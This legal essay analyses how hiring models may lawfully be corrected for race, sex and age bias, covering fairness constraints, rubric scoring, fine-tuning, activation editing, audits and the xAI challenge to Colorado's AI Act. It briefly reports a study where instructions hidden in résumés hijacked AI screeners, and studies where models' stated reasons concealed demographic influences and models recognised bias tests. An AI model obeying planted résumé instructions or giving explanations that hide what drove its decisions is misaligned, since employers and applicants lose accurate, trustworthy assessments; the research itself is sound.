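Some models use race or sex as an input when they score a new person, and the best argument for this is that it can make them more accurate. Ho and Xiang imagine a technology company whose model gives applicants credit for elective computer science courses. Minority students have taken fewer of these courses, partly because they felt alienated in them, so the number of courses poorly predicts how well they would do the job. If the model gives everyone the same credit, it underrates good minority candidates. Using group membership lets it give the courses less weight for minority candidates, which makes it more accurate and, by many definitions, fairer.

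Kim argues that this needn't be disparate treatment. The developer isn't aiming at any numerical result, and the effect on each person depends on their courses as well as their race, so some members of each group may gain and others may lose. In a footnote to *Bakke*, Justice Powell suggested that a university might not be giving a preference if it considered race only to correct established inaccuracies in predicting academic performance.

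This argument is sympathetic, but relying on it as a defence is risky. Bent describes a hypothetical city that promotes firefighters using a written test and a field test. The city has evidence that the written test predicts success only for white candidates and the field test only for the others, so it gives the written test 75% of the weight for white candidates and 25% for everyone else. Bent thinks this would violate Title VII even though the city's reasons are legitimate. Giving computer science courses a different weight by race is much the same.

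The Supreme Court also rejected accuracy as a defence in a pension case. Women in the plan lived about five years longer than men on average, so their pensions cost more. Ho and Xiang note that the Court still barred the plan from charging women more, holding that even a true generalisation about a group did not justify doing so. A model that discounts an applicant's courses because of the applicant's race relies on a generalisation of this kind.

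### Separate cut-offs and quotas

Separate cut-offs for each group carry the most legal risk, although they have technical advantages. Lipton and colleagues prove that, for any given pair of selection rates, the most accurate approach is to choose the people with the highest estimated chance of success in each group, provided the estimates are correct. Separate cut-offs also preserve the ranking within each group, and a developer can set them so that no member of the disadvantaged group loses a place.

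In the computer science data, the ordinary model had an impact ratio of 0.714. The fairness constraint raised it to 0.776 at most. Separate cut-offs raised it to 0.783 with the same accuracy, and to about 1 with accuracy less than 1% lower.

Separate cut-offs are explicit, which makes them easier to challenge in court. The applicant from A with 71 points can show discrimination because they would have had an interview under either the old cut-off of 70 or B's cut-off of 64. Kim agrees with the other scholars that methods designed to secure proportional outcomes are probably unlawful. Ho and Xiang liken separate credit-score thresholds to the bonus points that the Supreme Court struck down in *Gratz*, and think the thresholds would also violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In employment, the company would have to explain why section 703(l) doesn't apply.

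The company will choose the same people whether it reserves 54 interviews for B's highest scorers or uses a cut-off of 64, so calling the policy a quota makes no practical difference.

Physical tests are a narrow exception. Bent cites a case in which a court upheld a requirement of 30 push-ups for men and 14 for women because the sexes differ physiologically and the two standards were equally demanding. That reasoning doesn't extend to race, and it would be hard to apply to a model that scores résumés.

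The law therefore discourages companies from using the most accurate correction and leads them to use methods that may achieve less and harm some members of B. This is a drawback, but it follows from a rule that protects individuals from being sorted by race or sex, and greater efficiency alone doesn't give someone who accepts that rule a reason to reject it.

### Can affirmative action law justify a correction?

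If a correction is disparate treatment, a private employer's most promising defence is that the correction is part of a valid affirmative action plan under *Weber* and *Johnson*. Bent thinks many fairness constraints resemble the hiring goals in those cases. Bent also relies on *United States v. Brennan* (2011), in which the Second Circuit applied *Ricci* to throwing out the results of an old procedure, but treated setting up a new one to promote equal opportunity as possible affirmative action. A company that adds a constraint before it considers any applicants is setting up a new procedure.

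The main obstacle is that *Weber* and *Johnson* require a manifest imbalance, which a company with a biased model but a balanced workforce can't show. Bent would also let an employer act if an uncorrected model would probably produce a gap large enough to start a disparate-impact case, even if the employer would have a good defence. The proposal is sensible because it would let a company fix a model before it creates an imbalance. But Bent found support for it in EEOC guidelines that the agency has since withdrawn, so an employer would now have to persuade a court to extend two precedents that are themselves at risk.

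Bent also argues that algorithmic affirmative action should survive section 703(l). This argument seems more plausible for a training penalty than for separate cut-offs, which the section explicitly mentions.

Ho and Xiang recommend that governments rely on the public-contracting cases, such as *Croson*, which allow some racial preferences if a government has strong evidence that it contributed to discrimination. They think developers could also use this approach to determine how large a correction should be. For example, if a university found that its preference for alumni's children put minority applicants at an average disadvantage of 20 points, it would have grounds for a 20-point bonus. If biased ratings by a city's managers had lowered B's scores by three points on average, the city would have evidence for a three-point adjustment, but not for one of eight points, the full difference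 between 72 and 64.

They acknowledge that this approach leaves many disparities uncorrected, because an agency often can't trace them to its own conduct. An agency that trains a model on a technology company's hiring records may copy that company's bias without being responsible for it. Kim adds that a government has little incentive to collect proof of its own discrimination, since the people it harmed could use that proof to sue. Kim also notes that poor design choices can bias a model even if no official intended to discriminate. These objections are persuasive. The contracting cases might justify an occasional correction, but not the routine corrections that models need.

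### What did SFFA change?

The articles by Bent, Ho and Xiang, and Kim predate *SFFA*. Kim expected a ruling specific to higher education, and the holding is fairly specific, but the Court's reasoning weakens some arguments for correcting bias in models.

Adding more features to a model won't make its use of race lawful. Ho and Xiang already doubted that race does no harm as one input among hundreds, because the admissions system in *Gratz* also considered many factors. Harvard lost even though it used race much more flexibly than a points system does.

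The accuracy argument is weaker too. Fagan thinks *SFFA* very likely bars race as an input to an admissions algorithm, whatever the university's purpose. Fagan argues that using race to estimate something the university may lawfully value, such as courage, would be stereotyping, and that the university could read the applicant's essay instead. The technology company could likewise ask applicants about their computer science courses instead of inferring their experiences from their race. Kim points out that members of both groups can gain from a more accurate model, which partly answers the Court's objection about limited places but not its objection about stereotyping.

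*SFFA* still allows governments to remedy specific, identified discrimination, so the contracting cases remain available in principle, as do *Weber* and *Johnson* for private employers. However, Ho and Xiang warned that a stricter turn towards anticlassification could make the contracting cases unavailable too.

Kim's distinction between considering race in designing a process and using it to classify individuals also survived *SFFA*, which did not involve discarding a biased rating or choosing a better target. Fagan reads the decision as still allowing universities to recruit on neutral grounds that correlate with race, such as family background or speaking several languages, if these are not a disguise for racial selection. *Coalition for TJ*, which upheld a neutral admissions policy, also stands.

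It is harder to tell whether a training penalty is lawful, because *SFFA* supports arguments on both sides and doesn't settle the question. The finished model doesn't classify anyone by race, which favours the company. But the company trained it towards a numerical racial goal, which resembles the balancing that the Court condemned.

### Scoring applicants against a rubric

A recent method is meant to reduce bias without using group membership in training or prediction. It is designed for models that learn from biased human judgements of written applications. Such models often represent text as embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model computes from the text. Embeddings preserve a lot of information, including clues to the writer's sex or race.

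*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as correct and then added a known bias, raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of up to 2.5 points. They trained models on the altered scores and checked which applicants each model would place in the top 20%.

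Ordinary embeddings revealed applicants' sex almost perfectly. As the bias grew, a model that used them ranked fewer women in the top 20%, until almost none were left. Removing names, pronouns and other obvious clues did not solve the problem, because a model could still predict applicants' sex quite well from the remaining text.

The researchers then worked with admissions staff to write a rubric of 396 criteria, including grades in particular courses, seniority at work and the strength of recommendation letters. Language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series scored every application on each criterion, and the researchers trained a prediction model on those scores. Its predictions hardly changed when they switched the signs of an applicant's sex. At every level of added bias, it selected a more gender-balanced and better-qualified group than any other method they compared.

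A company that used this method would have a good defense to a disparate-treatment claim, because it would score everyone on the same criteria and could explain why each one mattered. By contrast, Isley and colleagues warn that stripping all information about sex from the embeddings might be illegal balancing. If the remaining information is independent of sex, the model must admit men and women at the same rate, even if one group is better qualified.

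The experiment's design favoured the rubric. Admissions staff helped write the criteria, and the same programme's original scores served as the correct answers, so the criteria unsurprisingly predicted those scores well. The researchers also added a bias that depended only on sex, whereas real bias can be subtler. Isley and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to undervalue public service because women do more of it and past evaluators marked women down. The rubric would still include public service, but the model might give it too little weight.

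A rubric also cannot remove a gap that comes from a legitimate criterion. If B's members have less relevant experience because other employers refused to hire them, a rubric that counts experience will still rank them lower. The company would then have to defend the gap as job-related or try a correction with more legal risk.

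## What happens when language models that judge people are fine-tuned or steered?

The rubric method uses a language model only to score applications against fixed criteria. An employer can also ask the model directly whom to interview. The model then reads the whole résumé, including the name, so there is no short list of features from which the employer could remove some. The employer can instead correct the model by training it further, giving it instructions, or editing the numbers it computes as it reads.

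The developer has also corrected the model for bias before an employer uses it. The employer may find that the model disadvantages group B, favours group B, or does neither, and the legal position differs in each case.

### How preference fine-tuning can pass on a bias

A developer first trains a base model to predict text, then post-trains it to behave as an assistant. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers. In preference fine-tuning, annotators compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. A developer could correct a hiring model this way by preferring the assessment in each pair that didn't depend on the applicant's name.

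Annotators' own biases can enter models in the same way. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested a common form of preference fine-tuning on data with a planted bias and on real judgements from 227 annotators. The trained models learned the annotators' shared bias in every setting, although an adjusted method removed most of it. The real judgements were biased towards features such as length and formatting, not race, so the experiment doesn't show that annotators' views about race have reached hiring models.

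### Anti-bias instructions

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan or offer someone a job. Within each kind, the questions differed only in the person's age, race and gender, for a total of 9,450 questions. Claude was more likely to answer yes for women, non-binary people and non-white people than for a 60-year-old white man, and less likely to answer yes for older people. The racial gaps shrank when the questions indicated race through names instead of stating it, and the gap for Black people was no longer statistically significant.

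Each gap is a difference in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model answers yes. A difference of 1.0 would raise a 50% chance to 73%. Telling the model that discrimination was illegal, or that it should ignore demographic details, cut the average difference to about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance to 54%. The answers otherwise stayed close to the originals.

This success did not hold when the prompts became more realistic. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave several commercial and open models real résumés under different names, along with one of four anti-bias instructions. With a simple prompt, the racial and gender gaps in interview rates were close to zero. They then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of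 candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. One model's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. The researchers suspected that diversity language from Meta's careers page was causing the gap, but the gap persisted when they removed that language.

An employer therefore can't test an instruction on a bare prompt and assume it will work in its real hiring system. Applicants can also hide instructions in their résumés. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found in *Can AI Judge You?* that these succeeded up to about 96% of the time without safeguards. Clearly separating the résumé from the employer's rules cut this to below 6%.

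### Editing the activations

Karvonen and Marks had more success with affine concept editing, a form of activation steering. It has four steps, which they carried out separately for race and gender at each layer of the model:

1. Run the model on descriptions of people from two groups, such as white and Black people, and average its activations for each group. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract r₂ from r₁, divide each number by its usual spread, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, u, that separates the groups.
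3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction: b = ½(⟨r₁, u⟩ + ⟨r₂, u⟩), where ⟨r, u⟩ measures how far r extends along u.
4. When the model reads a résumé, replace each activation vector v with v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u.

Suppose the white average is 4 along u and the Black average is 2, so b is 3. The edit moves a résumé at 3.8 down by 0.8 and a résumé at 2.2 up by 0.8. Both end at 3, and their components at right angles to u don't change.

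The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. The researchers had found the directions using short invented descriptions, but the edit also worked on real résumés. It even worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college. The edit also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. An employer that rents a closed model can't use this method, which requires access to the model's activations.

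Changing the model's decisions also doesn't prove that the information is gone. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trained classifiers to recover a person's original gender from the activations of Llama-2-7B, an older open model. They were right 78.1% of the time before steering and 99.3% of the time after steering with a common method that adds a direction to the activations. That method pushes activations towards a chosen gender, not to a midpoint, so the result may not apply to affine editing. But an employer that has steered its model shouldn't tell a court that the model no longer contains information about anyone's sex.

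### Which groups do the models favour?

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is the largest test of how names affect models' hiring decisions. The researchers gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except for a typically Black or typically white name. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, advanced applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women.

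Other studies found the opposite, or little or no bias. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (Roy et al., 2026) cites a 2024 study of résumé screening that found many of the same racial and gender disparities as in older hiring software, and a large 2025 experiment in which women's names scored higher but Black men's names scored lower. Its own test of four models on 210 résumés found little or no bias by name, including for Indian surnames associated with caste.

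Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, made 40,726 requests to five recent models about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant gap after they corrected for the number of tests. The order of the candidates mattered about as much as any measured demographic difference. When candidates in a ranking had identical qualifications and different names, the models always ranked them as tied, but they also did so when only a hobby differed. The models usually recognised these rankings as tests of bias, so a tie is weak evidence of how they would treat real applicants.

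These results are less contradictory than they look, because Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks also found little bias until they added realistic details. The wording of the job advertisement may matter too. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that many models score women higher, but it also describes a study in which ChatGPT's evaluations reproduced the gendered language of job advertisements in male-dominated fields.

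Stating a person's group outright seems to produce larger effects than implying it with a name. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations, using résumés that stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status. The post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. Employers can avoid giving a model such explicit labels by withholding candidates' answers to equal-opportunity questions.

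Older applicants are the most consistently disadvantaged group in the audits that tested age. All ten post-trained models in *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) favoured applicants under 35 over those above 45, by 1.2 to 12.7 points. A company that checks only for race and sex bias would miss age bias.

### Has fine-tuning caused an overcorrection?

Tamkin and colleagues could only speculate about why Claude 2.0 favoured some groups. They suggested that annotators' preferences might differ from the public's, or that the model might have overgeneralised from training meant to counteract racism and sexism. Gao and colleagues also present post-training as only a possible explanation, because their models differ in many other ways.

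Wang, Shen and Thaler have better evidence because they compared each of ten post-trained models with its own base model. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the disability penalty by 152%. These percentages are large because the starting points were small. The advantage for women, for example, rose from roughly 3% to 13%.

The base models also barely responded to qualifications, so their choices were close to random. Post-training increased the weight on each qualification by 235% to 352%. Much of the growth in the demographic effects could therefore come from the models choosing more consistently overall. Relative to qualifications, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew only modestly, and the disability penalty shrank.

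Bone and colleagues made a similar comparison using names, with a mostly different set of ten pairs of models, and found that post-training moved decisions towards Black and female applicants by much less, only 1.1 to 1.5 points on average. Two models accounted for nearly all of the racial shift. Both started with a bias of about 7 points against Black applicants and ended close to zero, which looks like a successful correction rather than an overcorrection. The shift against older applicants was larger, at 3.6 points, and appeared in eight of the ten models. The team traced it to supervised fine-tuning in the one model family whose intermediate versions they examined.

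*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) followed OLMo 3, an open model, through its training. Each stage of post-training made the model more likely overall to assume that a worker of unstated gender was a woman, but its stereotypes about occupations persisted.

Post-training as a whole has therefore changed how some models treat groups, but nobody has shown that deliberate anti-bias training caused the advantages for women and Black candidates. A clean test would be to post-train the same base model with and without the anti-discrimination examples and compare the results.

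### The same answer for every name, or equal selection rates?

A developer can aim for invariance, meaning that the model gives the same answer when only the name or stated group changes, or for demographic parity, meaning that groups are selected at equal rates. The two goals can conflict. Suppose the company's language model slightly favours B's names, and the company still has 270 interviews to give.

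| | Model that favours B's names | Same model made invariant | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews for A | 230 (28.75%) | 240 (30%) | 216 (27%) |
| Interviews for B | 40 (20%) | 30 (15%) | 54 (27%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Making the model invariant removes an unfair advantage and widens the gap, because the rest of B's résumés still score lower. US law may permit that gap if it comes from job-related qualifications, as *PopResume* (2026) notes, but an audit that changes only names can't show whether it does.

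The legal analysis that follows is tentative, since no court in either country appears to have ruled on a fine-tuned or steered language model.

In the United States, invariance is the safer goal. Title VII already forbids human managers to hold a name against someone because of the race it suggests, and an anti-bias instruction applies the same rule to a model. Activation editing carries slightly more legal risk because it measures how strongly each résumé signals race and shifts the model's activations accordingly. A challenger could argue that this is an adjustment based on race, which section 703(l) forbids for test results. But activation editing is more like a clerk who blacks out names before anyone reads the applications, and who has to recognise a name to remove it but treats every applicant alike.

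The company would still have to defend the remaining gap under disparate-impact law, and would be in a worse position to do so than before. The ten members of B who lost interviews might also claim that the company changed the model because of race. The company's best answer is that it wanted names to stop affecting the model's decisions, whatever the effect on the totals.

If the company leaves the tilt in place, a rejected applicant from A would have difficulty proving discrimination. A's selection rate is still higher, so those rates don't support a disparate-impact claim. Disparate treatment requires intent, and nobody at the company chose the tilt. A court might decide that a system that infers race from a name and acts on it is using race, regardless of what the employer knew. The applicant's case becomes much stronger if an audit revealed the tilt and managers kept the model because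 they liked the result.

Parity carries more risk under US law, and how much depends on the method. An instruction to equalise the two rates would lead the model to guess each applicant's race and favour B, in effect giving B a separate cut-off. Fine-tuning the model until the rates match is closer to the training penalty for predictive models, and the legality of that penalty is uncertain.

In Canada, the applicant from A could complain of direct discrimination without proving intent. An accidental tilt toward B probably couldn't qualify as a special program, because nobody designed it to reduce B's disadvantage. The company could adopt a program after finding the tilt, or deliberately instruct the model to favour B, but it would need the evidence any special program requires.

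Invariance isn't a complete defence in Canada either. The invariant model still selects members of group B for interviews at half the rate of group A, so B's members could allege adverse-effect discrimination. If a city used the model, they could also rely on the Charter.

### When identical treatment is a mistake

Some laws require or allow an employer to take a person's group into account. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can identify when to do this. Its 16,000 questions cover eight topics, and half call for treating groups differently. One topic is US law, for which a legally trained member of the team collected 66 situations where the law permits or requires a distinction. In one situation, a shop bans anything worn on the head. It can refuse to let an interviewee wear a baseball cap, but it may have to accommodate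 a hijab. In another, a synagogue can limit its search for an executive director to Reform Jews.

The team used two measures. Difference awareness is the share of questions the model answers correctly among those that call for a distinction between groups. Contextual awareness is c/(c + w), where c is the number of correct distinctions and w is the number of times the model distinguishes between groups it should treat alike. If 1,000 questions call for a distinction and a model makes 600 correct distinctions and 200 unwarranted ones, it scores 600/1,000 = 0.6 on difference awareness and 600/800 = 0.75 on contextual awareness.

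Two of the ten models scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on these measures. The older tests reward ignoring group membership, as do 32 of the 37 benchmarks the team reviewed. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Anti-bias instructions almost always reduced difference awareness. For example, one model correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation but denied it when told to be fair.

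One of those instructions, from Tamkin and colleagues, tells the model that it is "NOT legal to take into account ANY protected characteristics", which is wrong as a general statement of law. If an applicant explains that a two-year gap in employment was for disability treatment, a model that follows the instruction literally may disregard the explanation and mark the applicant down for the gap. The instruction would also stop a Canadian employer from using the model to fill a post lawfully reserved for women, like the union job in *Horne*.

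A better instruction might ask the model to identify any relevant difference first and then decide what follows from it. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) argues that models can often recognise relevant differences but use equal treatment as a shortcut when they must do both steps at once. Its two-step method outperformed single-step prompts across four benchmarks and ten models. An employer would still need to tell the model which distinctions the law allows, since a model told to look for differences may also find ones it should ignore.

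The answer also depends on the protected ground. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, criticises developers for applying one method to race, sex, age and disability as if they were the same. US constitutional law, for example, subjects a government's use of race to strict scrutiny but its use of sex to a less demanding test. The activation edit removes race and gender in the same way, and a matching edit for disability could erase information the employer needs to accommodate someone.

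### What could each side prove?

A rejected applicant can test a language model by changing the name on the résumé and running it again, which no one can do with a manager. The applicant would need access to the same version, instructions and settings, probably through a court order, and should repeat the test if the model's answers vary.

A general audit is weaker evidence about one person. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 treated both names alike in about 94% of the 24,024 pairs. It advanced only the white name in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443, and that difference of 510 pairs is the 2.12-point gap. An applicant who relies on the gap alone hasn't shown that their own name made a difference.

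Averages may be more useful in a class action. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. None of these audits tested Workday's software, but if it behaved like recent language models, the age claim would have the most support.

The model's own explanations are poor evidence for either side. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the race or gender signal, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automated search for such hidden influences and tests seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In one case, a sentence about an applicant's religion changed a loan decision. One answer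 described the applicant's debt ratio as an insurmountable problem, and the other described the same ratio as an acceptable risk. An employer therefore proves very little by citing the model's stated reasons to defend a rejection.

Training records could be better evidence of purpose. Instructions to annotators might show that a developer wanted names to have no effect, or that it wanted certain groups to do better. Comparing the base model with the finished one shows the effect of the training. But few developers publish their training data, so Wang, Shen and Thaler could examine it for only one model family, OLMo 3. They found less material about the treatment of disabled people than about race or gender, which might explain the disability penalty but doesn't prove that anyone intended it. An employer that rents a closed model may have no such records, and a developer's aims for a general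 assistant don't establish the employer's purpose in using it to hire.

The employer's instructions and code are easier to obtain. An edit that moves every résumé to the same midpoint is good evidence of a neutral aim, whereas code that raises only the résumés that read as B's shows a preference. The employer should keep its test results from before and after the correction. Vohra and Ravikiran recommend testing several formats, planting a known bias to check that the audit can detect it, and making sure the groups compared have equivalent applications. The employer should also run the tests with its own company details and selection rules, because such details changed Karvonen and Marks's results considerably.

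A Canadian employer that wants to help group B needs a written record of that aim to establish a special program. In the United States, a rejected applicant from group A could use the same record to prove discriminatory intent, unless the employer can show that the record is part of a valid affirmative action plan.

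## May a government require, exempt or forbid the steering of outputs?

In 2026, governments in the United States argued about whether developers must, may or must not steer their models' outputs. Colorado had passed a law that required developers to guard against discriminatory outputs and exempted some efforts to increase diversity. The federal government joined a lawsuit against that law, then proposed to treat some undisclosed steering as consumer deception.

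### Colorado's duty and its exemption

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, enacted in May 2024, applied to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, an important decision about someone's access to work, credit, housing, education or certain other services. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The bill defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact on a protected ground, so the duty covered both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The duties of companies that used the systems included a risk management program, impact assessments and notices to the people affected (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

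The law exempted systems whose sole purpose was to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". A company that used a model to find more people from B and invite them to apply would probably have qualified. The 72 and 64 cut-offs are harder to fit into the exemption because they change which of the same 1,000 applicants get an interview, and because the hiring model's main purpose is to find good employees.

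Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the law "with reservations", partly because it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. Attorney General Phil Weiser, who alone could enforce it, called it "really problematic" in 2025. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026 but made no other changes to it before the lawsuit began.

### xAI's free speech argument

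xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, sued Weiser on 9 April 2026. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) contains six constitutional claims, including that the law is too vague and that it regulates business outside Colorado. Its longest argument is about free speech.

A developer decides which texts to train a model on, which answers to reward and which instructions to put in front of every query. xAI argues that these choices are expression, like social media platforms' curation of posts, which the Supreme Court discussed in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Colorado's duty would force xAI to change its choices, because every method of reducing bias alters the data, the model or the instructions. xAI's examples include a developer who finds "he worked as an engineer" in the training data and adds "she worked as an engineer", and the anti-bias instructions that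 Tamkin and colleagues tested on Claude.

xAI then argues that the law discriminates by content, because it covers outputs about job applications but not outputs about protein folding. In xAI's view, the exemption also favours a viewpoint, because it approves of some disparities and condemns others. Either finding would normally lead a court to apply strict scrutiny. xAI adds that users have their own right to receive Grok's unaltered answers.

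This argument would be very strong against a law that told Grok's developer how to answer questions about history or politics. But Colorado's duty applied only to systems that help decide what happens to a person. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court remarked that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring doesn't become a regulation of speech just because it may require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only". An applicant's score of 65 is likewise mainly a step in a hiring decision. The Eleventh Circuit thought the Fearless Fund's free speech defence of its grant contest would probably fail.

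xAI's terms of service suggest that it can treat these uses differently. The consumer terms forbid people to use the chatbot for high-stakes automated decisions about matters such as credit or employment. The terms for business customers don't expressly forbid this. xAI could therefore add instructions or edit activations only when a business uses Grok to screen applicants, and leave the public chatbot alone. It would have a better objection if the only effective correction were to retrain the model that both products share.

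The complaint is more persuasive about the law's breadth. A system could count as a substantial factor if it generated "any content" that someone used as a basis for an important decision. xAI imagines a judge who asks a model to make a spreadsheet of applicants' names, law schools and grades. The spreadsheet poses almost no risk of bias, but the law might still have required the developer to complete its paperwork. A court could solve that problem by reading the law narrowly, without rejecting the duty of care.

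xAI is less consistent about whether Colorado needed a new law at all. In its free speech claim, it praises existing civil rights statutes as a less restrictive alternative because they target intentional discrimination. In its claim about interstate commerce, it argues that the same statutes already prohibit "discriminatory outcomes". If they do, Colorado's duty was less of a departure from existing law than xAI suggests.

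xAI also objects to having to publish how it manages the risk of discrimination, which it calls compelled speech. Cooper and colleagues note that it had already sued over a California law on training data transparency. A district court refused to block that law while the case continued, and xAI's appeal was pending in April 2026.

### The Justice Department's two arguments

The federal government joined the suit on 24 April. The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's law violated the Equal Protection Clause by both compelling and authorising discrimination, and did not rely on free speech.

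The argument about compulsion concerns disparate impact. According to the department's complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, companies had to monitor their results and correct them before any court had found anything unlawful. The department argues that disparities will inevitably appear and that a company that fears liability will adjust its system until they disappear. In its words, "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

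A state can't order private employers to prefer one race, but it isn't clear that Colorado did so. The state has not yet filed a defence, but it would have several good arguments. The definition covered only "unlawful" disparities, so a company with a justified gap had nothing to correct. The duty was to take reasonable care, not to reach equal selection rates. The same definition also covered differential treatment, which would include separate cut-offs. A company with an impact ratio of 0.5 could instead have discarded biased ratings or looked for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap.

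The department's argument is also too broad, because it would count against Title VII's disparate-impact rule, which puts similar pressure on employers. The Office of Legal Counsel regards that rule as constitutionally suspect, but the Supreme Court has not struck it down.

Colorado's law still put pressure on vendors, because it didn't explain what would make a disparity unlawful or how much care was reasonable. A vendor facing a penalty of $20,000 per violation might have decided that matching the two groups' rates was the easiest way to avoid it. That pressure is a good reason to write clearer standards, but a weaker reason to hold that the state compelled discrimination.

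The department argues that the exemption authorises companies to discriminate intentionally in the name of diversity. Colorado could answer that the exemption only limited the law's own definition. An employer that used racial cut-offs could still have been sued under Title VII, section 1981 or the state's older anti-discrimination statute. "Expanding a pool" may also mean only advertising widely, a practice the Eighth Circuit accepted in *Duffy v. Wolle*.

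This answer is incomplete. In *Reitman v. Mulkey* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down a provision of California's constitution that protected owners who refused to sell or rent to people of another race. The state had not itself discriminated, but the Court held that it had encouraged private owners to do so. Colorado's exemption was much narrower, but it treated one motive for discrimination more leniently than others. The department therefore has a stronger argument here than on compulsion. If it won only on this point, a court could remove the exemption and leave the duty in place.

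xAI makes a related claim. It argues that developers had to choose between building a truthful model, with all the costs of compliance, and building one that promotes diversity, which would be exempt. But the exemption required diversity to be a system's sole purpose. A general-purpose model like Grok could never have met that condition, so xAI did not really face this choice.

### A new law and a stalled lawsuit

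On 27 April, a magistrate judge put the case on hold at the parties' request. The order, reproduced by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, bars Weiser from investigating or penalising violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to make that request. Cooper and colleagues say the state promised not to enforce the law against xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) describes the whole law as paused, which fits the order's wording better.

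The order also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session, and Colorado soon passed one, before the original duty had taken effect. According to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), Senate Bill 26-189 replaced the earlier law on 14 May and set a compliance date of 1 January 2027.

The new law is narrower and mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions. *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the law covers technology whose output materially influences an important decision about a person. A company must give notice that it uses such technology. After an unfavourable decision, it must describe in plain language what role the technology played. The person can then ask how to correct inaccurate data, but can't demand changes to opinions, predictions or scores.

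In March the governor's working group proposed dropping the duty to reduce algorithmic discrimination, and the new law appears to do so. If so, most of what the department's two arguments challenged is no longer in the law, and xAI will have to rewrite much of its complaint. Its objections to compelled disclosure would matter more.

Under the change, an applicant from B whom the hiring model rejects will learn that a model was involved, which many applicants currently never find out. But the explanation will cover only that applicant's own case, so it won't show that the company interviews 30% of A's applicants and 15% of B's.

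*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) is the US Chamber of Commerce's response to Colorado's draft rules, dated 6 October. The draft kept the January start date, and the state said only that it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. As of 16 November, the court docket showed no request for an injunction and no ruling on the merits. The new law is therefore due to start in January, while the April order, as worded, still prevents Weiser from enforcing it.

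### The exemption in Colorado and in Canada

Canada's failed AI bill had a similar exemption. Its definition of "biased output" excluded outputs whose purpose and effect were to reduce a group's disadvantages. Colorado's exemption did not require any effect. It also mentioned "diversity", which a company can increase without helping a disadvantaged group. But Colorado's exemption covered only expanding a pool, while Canada's could have covered separate cut-offs.

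The constitutional differences matter more than the differences in wording. In Canada, the exception would have made the AI rules consistent with section 15(2) of the Charter and with the human rights statutes, which already protect ameliorative and special programs. If someone filed a human rights complaint, a company that relied on the exception could probably have defended the same correction as a special program.

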